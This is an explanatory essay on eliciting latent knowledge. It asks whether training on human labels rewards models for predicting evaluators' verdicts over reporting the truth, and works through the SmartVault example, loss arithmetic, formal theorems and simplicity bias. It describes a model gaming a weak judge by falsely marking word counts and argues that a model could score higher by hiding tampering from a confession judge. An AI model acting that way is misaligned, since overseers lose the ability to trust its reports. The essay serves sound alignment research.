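# Does supervised learning on human text reward imitating human evaluators over reporting what is true?

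## What a training label records

Supervised learning trains a computer program on examples paired with answers, called labels. People collect inputs, such as photographs, sentences or pieces of code, and supply a label for each one. A training procedure then adjusts the program until its outputs come close to the labels. For language models, the labels mostly come from people, directly or indirectly, and people make mistakes and miss things. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, have therefore asked what happens when a model infers more about a situation than its labellers can see. The model might report what it has inferred or predict what the labellers would have said, and on many questions these give the same answer.

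### One labelled example

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. The input is a short piece of code, and the label is the verdict of a human engineer who has read it, "correct" or "incorrect". Suppose the model outputs a probability for each verdict, say 0.8 for "correct" and 0.2 for "incorrect", and the engineer has written "correct".

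A number called the loss measures how far the output fell short. The usual choice for language models is cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

loss = −ln P(label | input)

Here the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the engineer had written "incorrect", the loss would have been −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. For a model that gave the engineer's verdict a probability of only 0.01, it would have been about 4.61. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the model's internal numbers by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next examples.

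If the code has a bug that the engineer overlooked, the label is still "correct" and the loss is still 0.22. The formula uses only the model's probability and the label, so what the code does when run affects the loss only if it influenced the engineer's label.

Over many examples, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which the labels occur, given the input. Suppose engineers label a certain kind of code "correct" nine times in ten. A model that assigns probability p to "correct" for such code has an average loss of −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.9, where the loss is about 0.33. A more confident model, with p = 0.99, has an average loss of about 0.47.

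### What language models train against

Large language models go through several stages of training, and each has its own target. *Pretraining* comes first. The model reads a vast body of existing text and at every point predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), with cross-entropy as the loss:

loss = −Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The label at position t is whatever the writer put there. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss on different text. The targets are now responses to instructions, and *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that developers aim to include only helpful responses.

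In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, so it is itself a supervised learner with human preferences as labels. The language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining. A newer variant replaces the reward model with a rule that checks an output against a reference answer, though *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) observes that this too depends on human annotation.

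The engineer, the writer of a web page and the person who picks the better of two answers all do the same job in these schemes. *Evaluator* is the general word for whoever or whatever does that job. An evaluator can be a person, a person assisted by software, a panel or a program.

### Truthful and honest

People who ask for a model that tells the truth may want its statements to be correct, or they may want it to say what it thinks. *Truthful AI* (2021), a report on standards for AI systems that make statements, distinguishes the two. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. It is "undeluded" if everything it believes is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. A system that never stated anything would count as truthful and honest, so these properties are worth having only in a system that also answers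 questions.

Friedl and colleagues turn this into a definition for answers to a single question. Let Y be the thing in question, for instance whether a footballer is offside. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the speaker's own model of the world, given what the speaker has observed:

Pr(Y = answer | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = any alternative | observations)

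The probabilities here are the speaker's and may be badly wrong.

Their example is a referee who relies on linesmen with a record of 99% accuracy. A linesman wrongly flags for offside, and the referee gives offside. The referee was honest but his decision was untruthful, and nobody with the same information could have done better. They also imagine a referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He overrules an accurate report and disallows a good goal. He is honest too, but this time his own false belief caused the error. A referee who believes the flag but allows the goal to please the home crowd is dishonest, even if the linesman was wrong and the decision is therefore correct.

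Calling a machine honest requires an account of what it believes, and there is no agreed account. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. They ask a model about a checkable fact in neutral terms, ask again in a setting that gives it a reason to lie, such as drafting a press statement, and compare the two answers with each other and with the fact. Across 27 models available by early 2025, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Those models are now old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they do show that accuracy can rise without honesty rising. The method detects a lie only when a model changes its answer under pressure, so it would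 pass a model that gave the same false answer every time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no way to tell what a model assesses as true.

### The diamond and the camera

The best-known example of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In its example, a building called the SmartVault uses many sensors and moving machinery to protect a diamond from burglars. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes in footage from a camera in the room and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the result in the forecast footage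 is good. Another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system uses it to search for actions whose forecasts people would judge good. People cannot follow most of the action sequences, but they can tell whether the footage shows a diamond.

Footage leaves things out, so a search for plans that produce good-looking footage can find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular account of the report, gives the simpler example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real one. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat those too, and because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system is already in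 a poor position.

They look to the predictor instead. Once the photograph is up, the image on screen no longer depends on what is in the room. A predictor that correctly forecasts a diamond on screen after the theft must have taken the photograph into account somewhere in its computation. In that sense, the model already contains the information. The report's title calls this *latent knowledge*, meaning what a model has worked out about the world that its evaluator cannot observe. A model can have such knowledge without having better instruments than its evaluator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator. Both have the same data, but the drone can get the size and distance of objects from the scans, while the operator sees an unreadable cloud of points.

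To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second set of outputs that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Answering just one question, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", would be enough. They train the reporter by supervised learning on cases where a weak AI runs the vault in ways simple enough for people to understand. For each case, labellers see the list of actions and the footage from before and after, then write down the answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that a reporter that answers well on these easy cases will still do so when a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can understand the list of actions.

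Two different reporters would do well on those easy cases. To describe them, the report treats the predictor and the human labeller as each having a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities, so that observing some changes the likely values of the others. Christiano and colleagues offer this as a simplification and expect real networks to be messier. The labeller's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net may have no such variable, and might instead record what occupies each point in space.

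The *direct translator* uses the predictor's variables to find the point in space that holds the diamond, then answers according to which of the labeller's categories that point falls under. Its answer is what a person ought to believe, given everything the predictor has worked out. The *human simulator* takes from the predictor only the footage and the actions, which are what a labeller would have, and applies the labeller's own reasoning to them to produce the answer the labeller would reach.

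The table below shows the answers to the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. In the last row, the actions are too intricate for the labeller to follow, but the predictor models their effects correctly.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Labeller | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
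| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The robber takes it behind a photograph over the lens | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If training produced the human simulator, the owner would gain nothing by asking it questions. A plan that used a photograph would produce both a good picture and a reassuring answer, so the search for approved plans would favor it as much as before.

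The direct translator is honest but can still be wrong. If the predictor had missed the photograph, the direct translator would incorrectly answer "yes". Christiano and colleagues do not count such a case as a failure, because they reserve the word for plainly wrong answers to a question the model understands, when the model has the information to do better. The human simulator is truthful whenever the labeller is right. In the first two rows its answers even count as honest under the definition of Friedl and colleagues, which considers only the answer, not how the system produced it. But they call a system honest only if its answers are honest in all circumstances, and the human simulator fails that test in the third row.

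The direct translator and the human simulator have other names in the literature. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) calls the direct translator the "intended policy". Its counterpart to the human simulator is the "instrumental policy", a slightly broader category that covers any way of answering well only because good answers happen to lower the loss. Friedl and colleagues use "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator may not be a person. In their code example, the direct translator gives its own best estimate of whether the code works, and the human simulator predicts the engineer's verdict. The two differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to catch.

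### The question

A label records what an evaluator said about a case. A model trained on such labels might become a human simulator, which predicts what the evaluator would say, or a direct translator, which puts its own best estimate into words. Training could favour the human simulator in two ways. The human simulator might reach a lower loss on the training examples, or the two might reach the same loss but gradient descent might find the human simulator more easily.

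## The argument that labels favour imitating the person who gave them

The argument for expecting a human simulator has four premises.

1. The training objective can depend only on what the evaluator observes.
2. A capable model can predict what the evaluator will say.
3. On the training examples, a human simulator therefore scores at least as well as a direct translator.
4. On some other cases, the two give different answers.

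If some labels are wrong in ways that a model can predict from the input, the human simulator reaches a lower loss than the direct translator, so training rewards imitation. If no label is wrong, the two reach the same loss and training favours neither. People often conflate these two conclusions, although they call for different remedies. Correcting the wrong labels removes the reward for imitation, but correct labels alone don't make training favour the direct translator.

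### What the objective can depend on

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the limit on the objective with a model that answers questions about the weather. The model and its developers receive the same measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check an answer about rainfall against the record and reward it if it is correct. Nobody measured sunshine. The model may still guess well whether the sun was shining, because sunshine affects what the instruments measured, but the developers can only reward it for agreeing with their own guess.

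Better instruments extend what people can observe. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but they could not check its calculated position by observation until Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in September 1846. It was one degree from where they had calculated. Friedl and colleagues still doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

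Using a proper scoring rule does not solve the problem. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probabilities he really holds. Cross-entropy is such a rule, but in supervised learning it scores predictions against the label rather than the outcome. It therefore rewards the model for reporting its actual probability that the engineer will write "correct", which can be very different from its probability that the code works.

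Friedl and colleagues add that training has to produce honesty that lasts after the rewards stop. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, because the winner actually receives it. A language model in use, by contrast, gets no reward for an honest answer.

### A thousand labels

Suppose a training set has 1,000 yes/no questions and the evaluator answered 50 of them wrongly. Those 50 are exactly the questions of one recognisable kind, such as those about code that fails only on an empty input. Suppose also that the model has the right answer to all 1,000.

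A direct translator that is 99% sure of the truth gives the true answer a probability of 0.99. On the 950 correct labels, its loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). On the 50 wrong labels, it gave the label a probability of only 0.01, so its loss there is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61. The average is

0.95 × 0.010 + 0.05 × 4.605 ≈ 0.24

A translator can lower its loss a little by hedging. If it always gives the true answer a probability of 0.95, its average loss is about 0.20, the lowest possible for any fixed level of confidence. The human simulator gives a probability of 0.99 to whatever the evaluator wrote, right or wrong, and its average loss is about 0.01.

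| Reporter | Loss on a correct label | Loss on a wrong label | Average with 50 wrong labels | Average with none wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, 99% sure of the truth | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Direct translator, hedging at 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Human simulator, 99% sure of the label | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The translator could limit its hedging to the kind of case that the evaluator gets wrong. If it gave both answers a probability of 0.5 there and kept its 0.99 confidence elsewhere, its average loss would fall to about 0.04. But 0.5 would not be the model's own estimate, so the reporter would already have stopped being a direct translator in those cases. Lowering the loss further would mean moving past 0.5 towards the wrong answer, and gradient descent pushes in that direction throughout.

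A small number of wrong labels can be enough to make training favour the simulator. Each wrong label in the example adds about 4.6 nats more to the confident translator's loss than to the simulator's, and these differences add up as the data grow. If a training method initially favoured the direct translator by 1,000 nats, about 218 such labels would cancel that advantage. Christiano argued more generally in 2021 that if developers keep collecting data and keep making occasional mistakes without correcting for them, training will end at the human simulator, however strongly it favoured the direct translator at the start.

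This happens only if the simulator can predict which labels are wrong. If the 50 wrong labels were random slips, it could not, and it could do no better than the hedging translator's 0.20.

When no labels are wrong, the confident translator and the simulator tie at 0.01. Astral Codex Ten says that an AI in this position might as well flip a coin.

Even then, the tie is exact only when an answer can be worded in just one way. When the label is a sentence, the labeller has chosen one of many correct phrasings. A reader of Christiano's 2021 essay on generalization pointed out that to predict which one, a model probably needs a fairly good understanding of how a person thinks. Suppose eight phrasings are equally correct. A translator that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, even though every phrasing is correct. A simulator that gives the labeller's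 chosen phrasing a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 nats. A translator could in principle learn the labeller's style without learning his mistakes, but it would have to model him to some extent. Christiano agreed that developers would have to do something clever before the direct translator could plausibly have the lowest loss.

### Using only labels that people are sure of

An obvious response is to train only on questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano called this the *naive training strategy*. He imagined an AI that learns to do a job, such as making money for its owner, while also learning to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the owner's account. It learns to answer questions from easy cases, as the SmartVault's reporter does, with the same hope that good answers will carry over to harder questions.

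If the AI bought a stock because it expects a merger announcement, it should mention the announcement when asked. If it expects the announcement because it has inferred that executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention the talks too.

From conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected some strategy to make models generalise in this way. He thought many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. He saw two main dangers. The first was that the labels might contain predictable errors, which would give the human simulator the lower loss. The second was that a model that already had to predict people for its task could reuse that ability to predict its labellers, which could affect which reporter gradient descent finds when the losses are equal.

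In the SmartVault report, Christiano and colleagues write that if the labeller ever makes a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, which copies the mistake. They largely set this danger aside, because they see many plausible ways to get the error rate so low that the training set would contain no mistakes. They also think the direct translator would be hard to obtain even from perfect labels, and that a method good enough to obtain it reliably would probably tolerate a few wrong labels.

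Their confidence about clean labels may be too high, because people can be wrong about things they feel sure of. *Averaging Bias* (2026) documents a recurring error of this kind in judgements of whether a text is faithful to its source. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole text unfaithful, so the verdict on a text should match the lowest verdict on any of its sentences. The authors had five language models score the sentences in four benchmarks and compared the scores with human verdicts on whole texts. On two benchmarks, the human verdicts were closer to the average sentence score than to the lowest for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. The authors also checked by hand and found real errors in texts that people had judged faithful.

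If one sentence in a ten-sentence text is false, a strict checker would reject the text, but human evaluators will often approve it. A model can predict their approval from how much of the text is sound, so a model that averaged across sentences would score better on their labels than one that rejected any text with a false sentence. *Averaging Bias* warns that models trained on these labels may learn to average too, but this is a conjecture, not a measured result. The same bias affects how automatic checkers are ranked, since a checker that averages as people do will agree with them more often than a stricter one.

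Christiano's own partial repair drops imitation as the objective. Evaluators instead compare two of the model's answers, and training penalises an answer only when they are confident that it is unambiguously worse than the other. This deals with the problem of phrasing, because training never penalises either of two correct wordings of the same answer.

It also narrows the range of mistakes that matter. In one of Christiano's examples, a person looks into a room to count the chairs and misses a hidden one. This mistake does damage only if the model has detected the chair and gives the right number, and the evaluator confidently marks that answer wrong. Christiano hoped that evaluators could also ask the model how they might have gone wrong. They would then only have to recognise its account of the error as plausible, rather than find the error themselves.

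He said that the repair still had many problems. It also doesn't remove mistakes that people make confidently, and someone who approves a text with one false sentence may have no doubt about it. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of later work with Christiano, describes many problems with the larger proposal that included the repair, and patches for some of them.

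Developers could also use a better evaluator, made up of several people with more footage, more time and help from software. That would reduce errors, but a model might then learn to predict the better evaluator. Christiano made this point about the idea of adding carefully labelled examples of blackmail so that a model would learn to report it. The model can learn to imitate whatever process produced the labels, and developers cannot supply correct labels for cases where that process fails.

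*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) accepts that models will fit the systematic errors of whoever judges them and tries to control which judge they fit. During training, the model receives a description of its evaluator and learns to match its response to that description. In deployment, the developers substitute a description of an ideal evaluator. They hope the model will attribute the errors to the evaluator described in training and stop reproducing them. Success depends on how the model generalizes to an evaluator who never gave feedback, which the labels alone do not determine.

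Changing how the evaluator gives rewards can also weaken the incentive. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a human judge who compares answers from different systems and wants to reward the better-informed one. If the reward simply followed the judge's belief about which system was informed, a system could improve its chances by giving answers the judge was already inclined to accept. In the model's equilibrium, the judge's choice between the systems counteracts this. The result applies most naturally to training on comparisons, because labels already stored in a dataset can't be adjusted in response to a system's strategy.

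### Three theorems

Friedl and colleagues formalise the argument with *causal influence diagrams*, which are networks of variables with arrows for causal influence. Circles stand for features of the environment, squares for decisions and diamonds for the score that a decision earns. An arrow from a variable into a square means that the decision-maker can see that variable.

The diagram for the code example has four main variables. Y is whether the code is correct, D is the model's answer, E is the engineer's verdict and U is the score, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues draw two versions. In one, an arrow runs from Y to E because the engineer can see directly whether the code works. In the other, that arrow is missing and the engineer has to infer whether the code works from what he can see. Replacing ordinary code with code that conceals subtle failures can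 remove the arrow. The score depends on E in both versions.

They call a change like this a distributional shift, and they call a model *robustly capable* if it gives the best-scoring answers under every shift. Suppose the weather model learns that its wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind", while the developers check its answers against another station. A robustly capable model would stop repeating the reading and infer the wind from the other measurements.

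Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. It assumes that the model's observations settle the question, that the best answers depend on how the world is, and that an answer affects nothing except the score. The proof builds on a result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that a model that loses little score under any shift must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the lost score. Because the observations settle the question, the correct causal model gives the true answer a probability of 1. Once the error in the model's causal model falls below one half, the model must also consider the true answer the most probable, so above that level of capability its honest answers are the true ones.

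The incentive also applies to less capable models. Suppose a football referee earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review confirms. Because the reward depends on what actually happened, his best policy is to make the call he thinks is most likely correct, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes *learnable mistakes* during training. Friedl and colleagues define these from the model's side. There must be some question in the training data for which the verdict that the model should expect differs from the answer that the model should believe:

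most probable E, given the observations ≠ most probable Y, given the observations

The theorem concludes that every robustly capable model is then an evaluation simulator, the paper's more general term for a human simulator. The proof is that, in such a case, the model scores 1 for matching E and 0 for giving the most probable value of Y. A robustly capable model gives the best-scoring answer, which is the evaluator's. By the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1, it does not believe that answer, so the answer is dishonest.

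The guarantee covers only models that score as well as possible. A weaker model that cannot recognise the cases its evaluator gets wrong gets no higher score from imitating the evaluator in those cases. By this argument, the incentive to imitate grows with capability.

The theorem is also narrower than the loss calculation, because it concerns a single answer instead of a set of probabilities. Suppose engineers miss a certain kind of bug 30% of the time. Their most likely verdict is still correct, so these mistakes do not count as learnable and the best single answer is honest. But cross-entropy would still pull the model's stated confidence towards the engineers' success rate of 70%, even while its most probable answer remained true.

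Friedl and colleagues use the idea of *goal misgeneralisation* for the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. They define a model's goal as whatever score its answers maximise. A model misgeneralises its goal if its answers maximise the training score during training but, under new conditions, maximise some other score and do very badly on the original one. They distinguish this from ordinary failure. A model that answered at random on difficult code would be incapable, whereas one that correctly predicted the engineer's verdict on the code would be competent at the wrong task.

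This can happen when the training environment is ambiguous between two goals. The code labels are ambiguous if the engineer never errs on them, because two scores then pick out the same best answers:

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given the observations, otherwise 0

Ũ = 1 if D = E, otherwise 0

The two scores differ on code with bugs that the engineer would miss. Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is always right in training and wrong under at least one condition outside training. It also assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable models, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. The theorem concludes that the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

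Theorem 5.2 is weaker than Theorem 5.1. Under Theorem 5.1, learnable mistakes make every optimal model a simulator, while Theorem 5.2 shows only that clean labels do not rule a simulator out. Much of this second result follows directly from the assumption of indifference. If training might produce any model that does perfectly on the examples, and a simulator does perfectly on them, then training might produce a simulator. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution needs something other than the labels to lead training to the direct translator. Demanding more capability is not enough. Friedl and colleagues mention a strategy of training until the model reaches some threshold, but on clean labels a good simulator would reach it too.

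Their abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on a model's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest model. The theorem itself requires indifference, which a method can lack even if it judges only behaviour. For example, gradient descent takes its signal from the model's outputs, but it may reach some networks far more readily than others that produce the same outputs. Developers might also use evidence from inside the model, and their method would then no longer depend on behaviour alone.

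The framework leaves out some further difficulties by assuming that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The SmartVault's predictor might not satisfy the first assumption, and Friedl and colleagues say it is unclear what an honest answer would be when a question corresponds to nothing in the model's picture of the world. They also assume that the model is never mistaken about what it observes. Their formula for the evaluator's feedback assumes that the evaluator correctly understands how the world works, which they call overly optimistic. Real evaluators can go wrong because they see too little or misunderstand what they see.

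### How well a model knows its evaluator

The theorems concern models that predict their evaluators as well as the available information allows. A 2026 discussion under *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, tested how much depends on that condition. The post is about a method in which a model completes a task and then writes a separate confession, which a judge scores for honesty alone. The model keeps whatever reward it got for the task, even if it got that reward by cheating.

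In one experiment by Barak and colleagues, a model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words. The same weak judge, which was bad at counting, scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge on the task, for instance by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge became worse at catching these failures, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues argue that admitting a failure is easier than inventing a convincing lie, and that an admission is easier for a judge to verify.

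One commenter objected that the method would still favour imitation. He wrote that language models cope well with noise in their training data but pick up bias. In relationship advice, for example, he said the sympathy models show depends on whether the user mentions a boyfriend or a girlfriend. Good advice might earn a reward 80% of the time, while an exact simulation of what a Reddit user would say would earn one every time, so training would produce the simulation. The percentages are illustrative guesses. The comparison is the same as in the example of the thousand labels, where the translator matches 95% of the labels and the simulator matches all of them.

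Another participant replied that no model can predict its evaluator that well. A simulator has to infer how the human is judging each case, and may get it wrong, while an honest model does not need to make that inference. If the training scenarios are varied enough and the evaluators hard enough to predict, reporting what is true could score better.

This reply is strong when the labels are correct, because a translator that knows the truth would then match every label, while a simulator with a faulty picture of the evaluator would not. Training would therefore favour the translator. The reply is much weaker when the model can recognise some of the labelling errors, because it can then combine translation and simulation, giving its own best answer in general and the evaluator's answer wherever it expects the evaluator to be wrong.

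Suppose a model in the thousand-label example recognises only 10 of the 50 cases that the evaluator gets wrong. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to the evaluator's label in those 10 cases and about 0.96 to the truth in the other 990. Its average loss is about 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the best translator that hedges equally in every case. Even a poor understanding of the evaluator therefore lowers the loss, and recognising more kinds of mistake lowers it further.

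Barak answered in the discussion that honesty is the safer choice for a model with imperfect knowledge. A model that could predict with certainty what it would get away with saying might well learn to say that. A less certain model does better to confess, because it can show the judge evidence of what it did and the judge will almost certainly accept it.

A critic in the thread replied that subtle misconduct could reverse the odds. Suppose the model has tampered with a measurement in a way that is hard to explain. If it confesses only to some trivial fault, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, whereas if it confesses to the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate. With equal penalties, the model scores higher on average by concealing the tampering.

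Barak said his team was giving the judge more computation than the model and heavily penalising any tampering left out of a confession. On the critic's figures, that penalty would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for a confession that the judge misunderstands, or more than 50,000 times if the chance of detection fell to one in a million.

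## Which answer a network learns when the labels fit both

When every label is correct and the two reporters fit the labels equally well, which one the network learns depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data just as well. The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumed a method with no known inductive bias, but real methods have one.

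### The pull towards simple solutions

The best-documented leaning of neural networks is towards simple functions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain it as a saving in the length of a message. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset when he already has the inputs. You could send a model p that predicts the labels, then whatever extra information he needs to correct its predictions. The length of the whole message is

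total cost = L(p) − Σ log₂ p(label | input)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model. On average over datasets of N examples, the part that differs from one model to another is L(p) + N × D(p). Here D(p) is the number of bits per label that p wastes compared with a model that has the label frequencies exactly right. A complicated model wins only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to repay its longer description.

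Marty and colleagues tested this on networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images came from several sources and offered three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a pattern of pixels along the right edge that identified the source. The link between colour and label varied between sources. In one setting, networks with little data relied on colour and networks with more data relied on shape. In another, they relied on shape until they had enough data to make memorising the pixel patterns worthwhile. The patterns fitted the training labels better than shape did, but could mislead a network on images from a new source. Across all the variations, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the actual sizes.

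Two reporters that fit perfect labels equally well have the same D, so more data of the same kind can't separate them. The one with the shorter description wins at any dataset size. If the labels contain predictable errors, the human simulator corresponds to the pixel patterns, and with enough data it wins even if its description is longer.

The digit experiments don't show which reporter is simpler, and simplicity here can only be defined relative to a particular network. Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a solution's description from how quickly a network learns it. They suggest that pretraining makes complicated solutions easier to learn because the network already contains parts of them. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that the bias toward simple solutions depends on design choices, above all on the activation function, the formula that each artificial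 neuron applies to its input. It also notes that the bias appears in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

Developers can weaken the preference by changing the training data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) briefly trains a small model, picks out the examples that are hard for it, and repeats or rephrases them in the full model's training data. The full model then learns easy and difficult features at more even speeds. This probably has little effect on which reporter the model learns, because repeating a hard example doesn't separate two reporters that answer it identically. If some labels are wrong, those examples may well be among the hard ones that get repeated.

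### Which reporter is simpler

The case for the direct translator is that it has less to compute than a human simulator. The predictor has already computed what happened in the vault, so the translator only has to find where each of the labeller's concepts appears in that result. A human simulator needs the labeller's entire picture of the world, a way to reason with it and a way to extract the footage. Christiano and colleagues suggest increasing this difference by training a reporter to answer only one question. The translator would then need one concept, while the simulator would still need most of what the labeller believes about cameras, robbers and diamonds.

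Some evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find linear directions in a model's internal activity that carry information about truth, without labeling those internal states. A linear direction is a list of weights, one for each internal value. If one such list were enough to read off whether a statement is true, translation would take very little computation. But the list might instead pick out what people generally believe, which agrees with the truth on easy questions.

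The argument for expecting imitation starts with a model that has to predict people anyway. Evan Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares two models that differ only in their last step. Both build a picture of the world from the input and deduce further facts from it. The honest model translates the question into its internal language, finds the answer there and translates it back into words. The mimic looks among the deduced facts for one of the form "a person who is asked this question replies as follows" and copies out the reply. It can treat the question as a meaningless string of characters. The large, complex model of people is in the shared part, so the mimic doesn't have to add it, while the honest model has to add a map between its internal language and English.

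The honest model may also be able to reuse the model of people, since a model of the world that includes people talking must contain information about what words mean. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this would remove the mimic's advantage, but he gave two cases where it might not. If the world model represents people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, with their biases mixed in, the simplest way to reuse their understanding of language might be to copy the biases too. The "honest" model would then give the same wrong answers as the mimic.

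### Where is the diamond?

Simulating a human evaluator can be easier than reporting what is true, even for a network that has no other use for a model of people. This can happen because of *ontology mismatch*, where the network's internal concepts differ from the ones people use. The SmartVault's predictor is a mild case. It has no variable for where the diamond is, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a simple search through its points in space would settle the question.

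Suppose the predictor tracks atoms instead. A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams and contains about 10²² carbon atoms. If the vault measures 5 by 5 by 3 metres, the air in it adds roughly 2 × 10²⁷ molecules. To answer "Where is the diamond?", the translator might have to

1. go through all the atoms and pick out carbon atoms bonded to four others in the arrangement found in diamond,
2. group these into connected pieces and discard any that are much too small,
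3. find the pedestal, which is harder because no particular arrangement of atoms makes something a pedestal,
4. work out whether the stone is resting on it, and if not, whether it is in the vault, in somebody's bag or out of the country.

The human simulator skips all of this and predicts what a person would conclude from the forecast footage, which has perhaps two million pixels per frame.

If the predictor tracked the fields of particle physics instead of atoms, the translator would have to find the atoms before it could start on step 1, so its rules would be longer and it would have more to compute. The simulator's job would stay the same, because the footage would have just as many pixels and the labeller would reason about them in the same way. The simulator's complexity depends on the labeller's model of the world, while the translator's depends on how much the predictor's model differs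 from the labeller's. A large and strange enough predictor could therefore make the translator more complex than the simulator, however much simpler the translator was at first.

Christiano also writes the comparison in symbols. A state of the world is s in the labeller's terms and s′ in the predictor's terms. The labeller assigns probabilities P to states s, the predictor assigns probabilities P′ to states s′, and the map c turns each s′ into the corresponding s.

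simulator's answer = Answer(question, P(s | footage))

translator's answer = Answer(question, c(P′(s′ | footage)))

The simulator and the translator both contain the function *Answer*, which puts a state of the labeller's world into words. Since the predictor already supplies P′, the simulator has to add P and the translator has to add c. Nobody has shown in general whether P or c is shorter. Christiano called his own argument that c could be longer "kind of shaky".

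The atoms example is simplified, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't particularly realistic. They also say that nobody could add layers of physics forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. They think a clean mismatch between atoms and solid objects is unlikely in practice, and worry more about messy mismatches, in which a network's internal categories don't match any concept people would recognise.

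One reader of the SmartVault report objected that the simulator would become more demanding too. If AI assistants help the labellers, more computation allows for better assistants as well as a better predictor, so the simulator has to imitate better-informed people. Christiano agreed that something like this applied. He was more hopeful about making the simulator need more computation than about making its description longer, because there may be a limit to the complexity of what people can discover by doing science.

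### Trying to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a possible world where it would produce a bad reporter. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to defeat the strategy. The counterexamples below therefore show that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, but they do not show how often it would fail.

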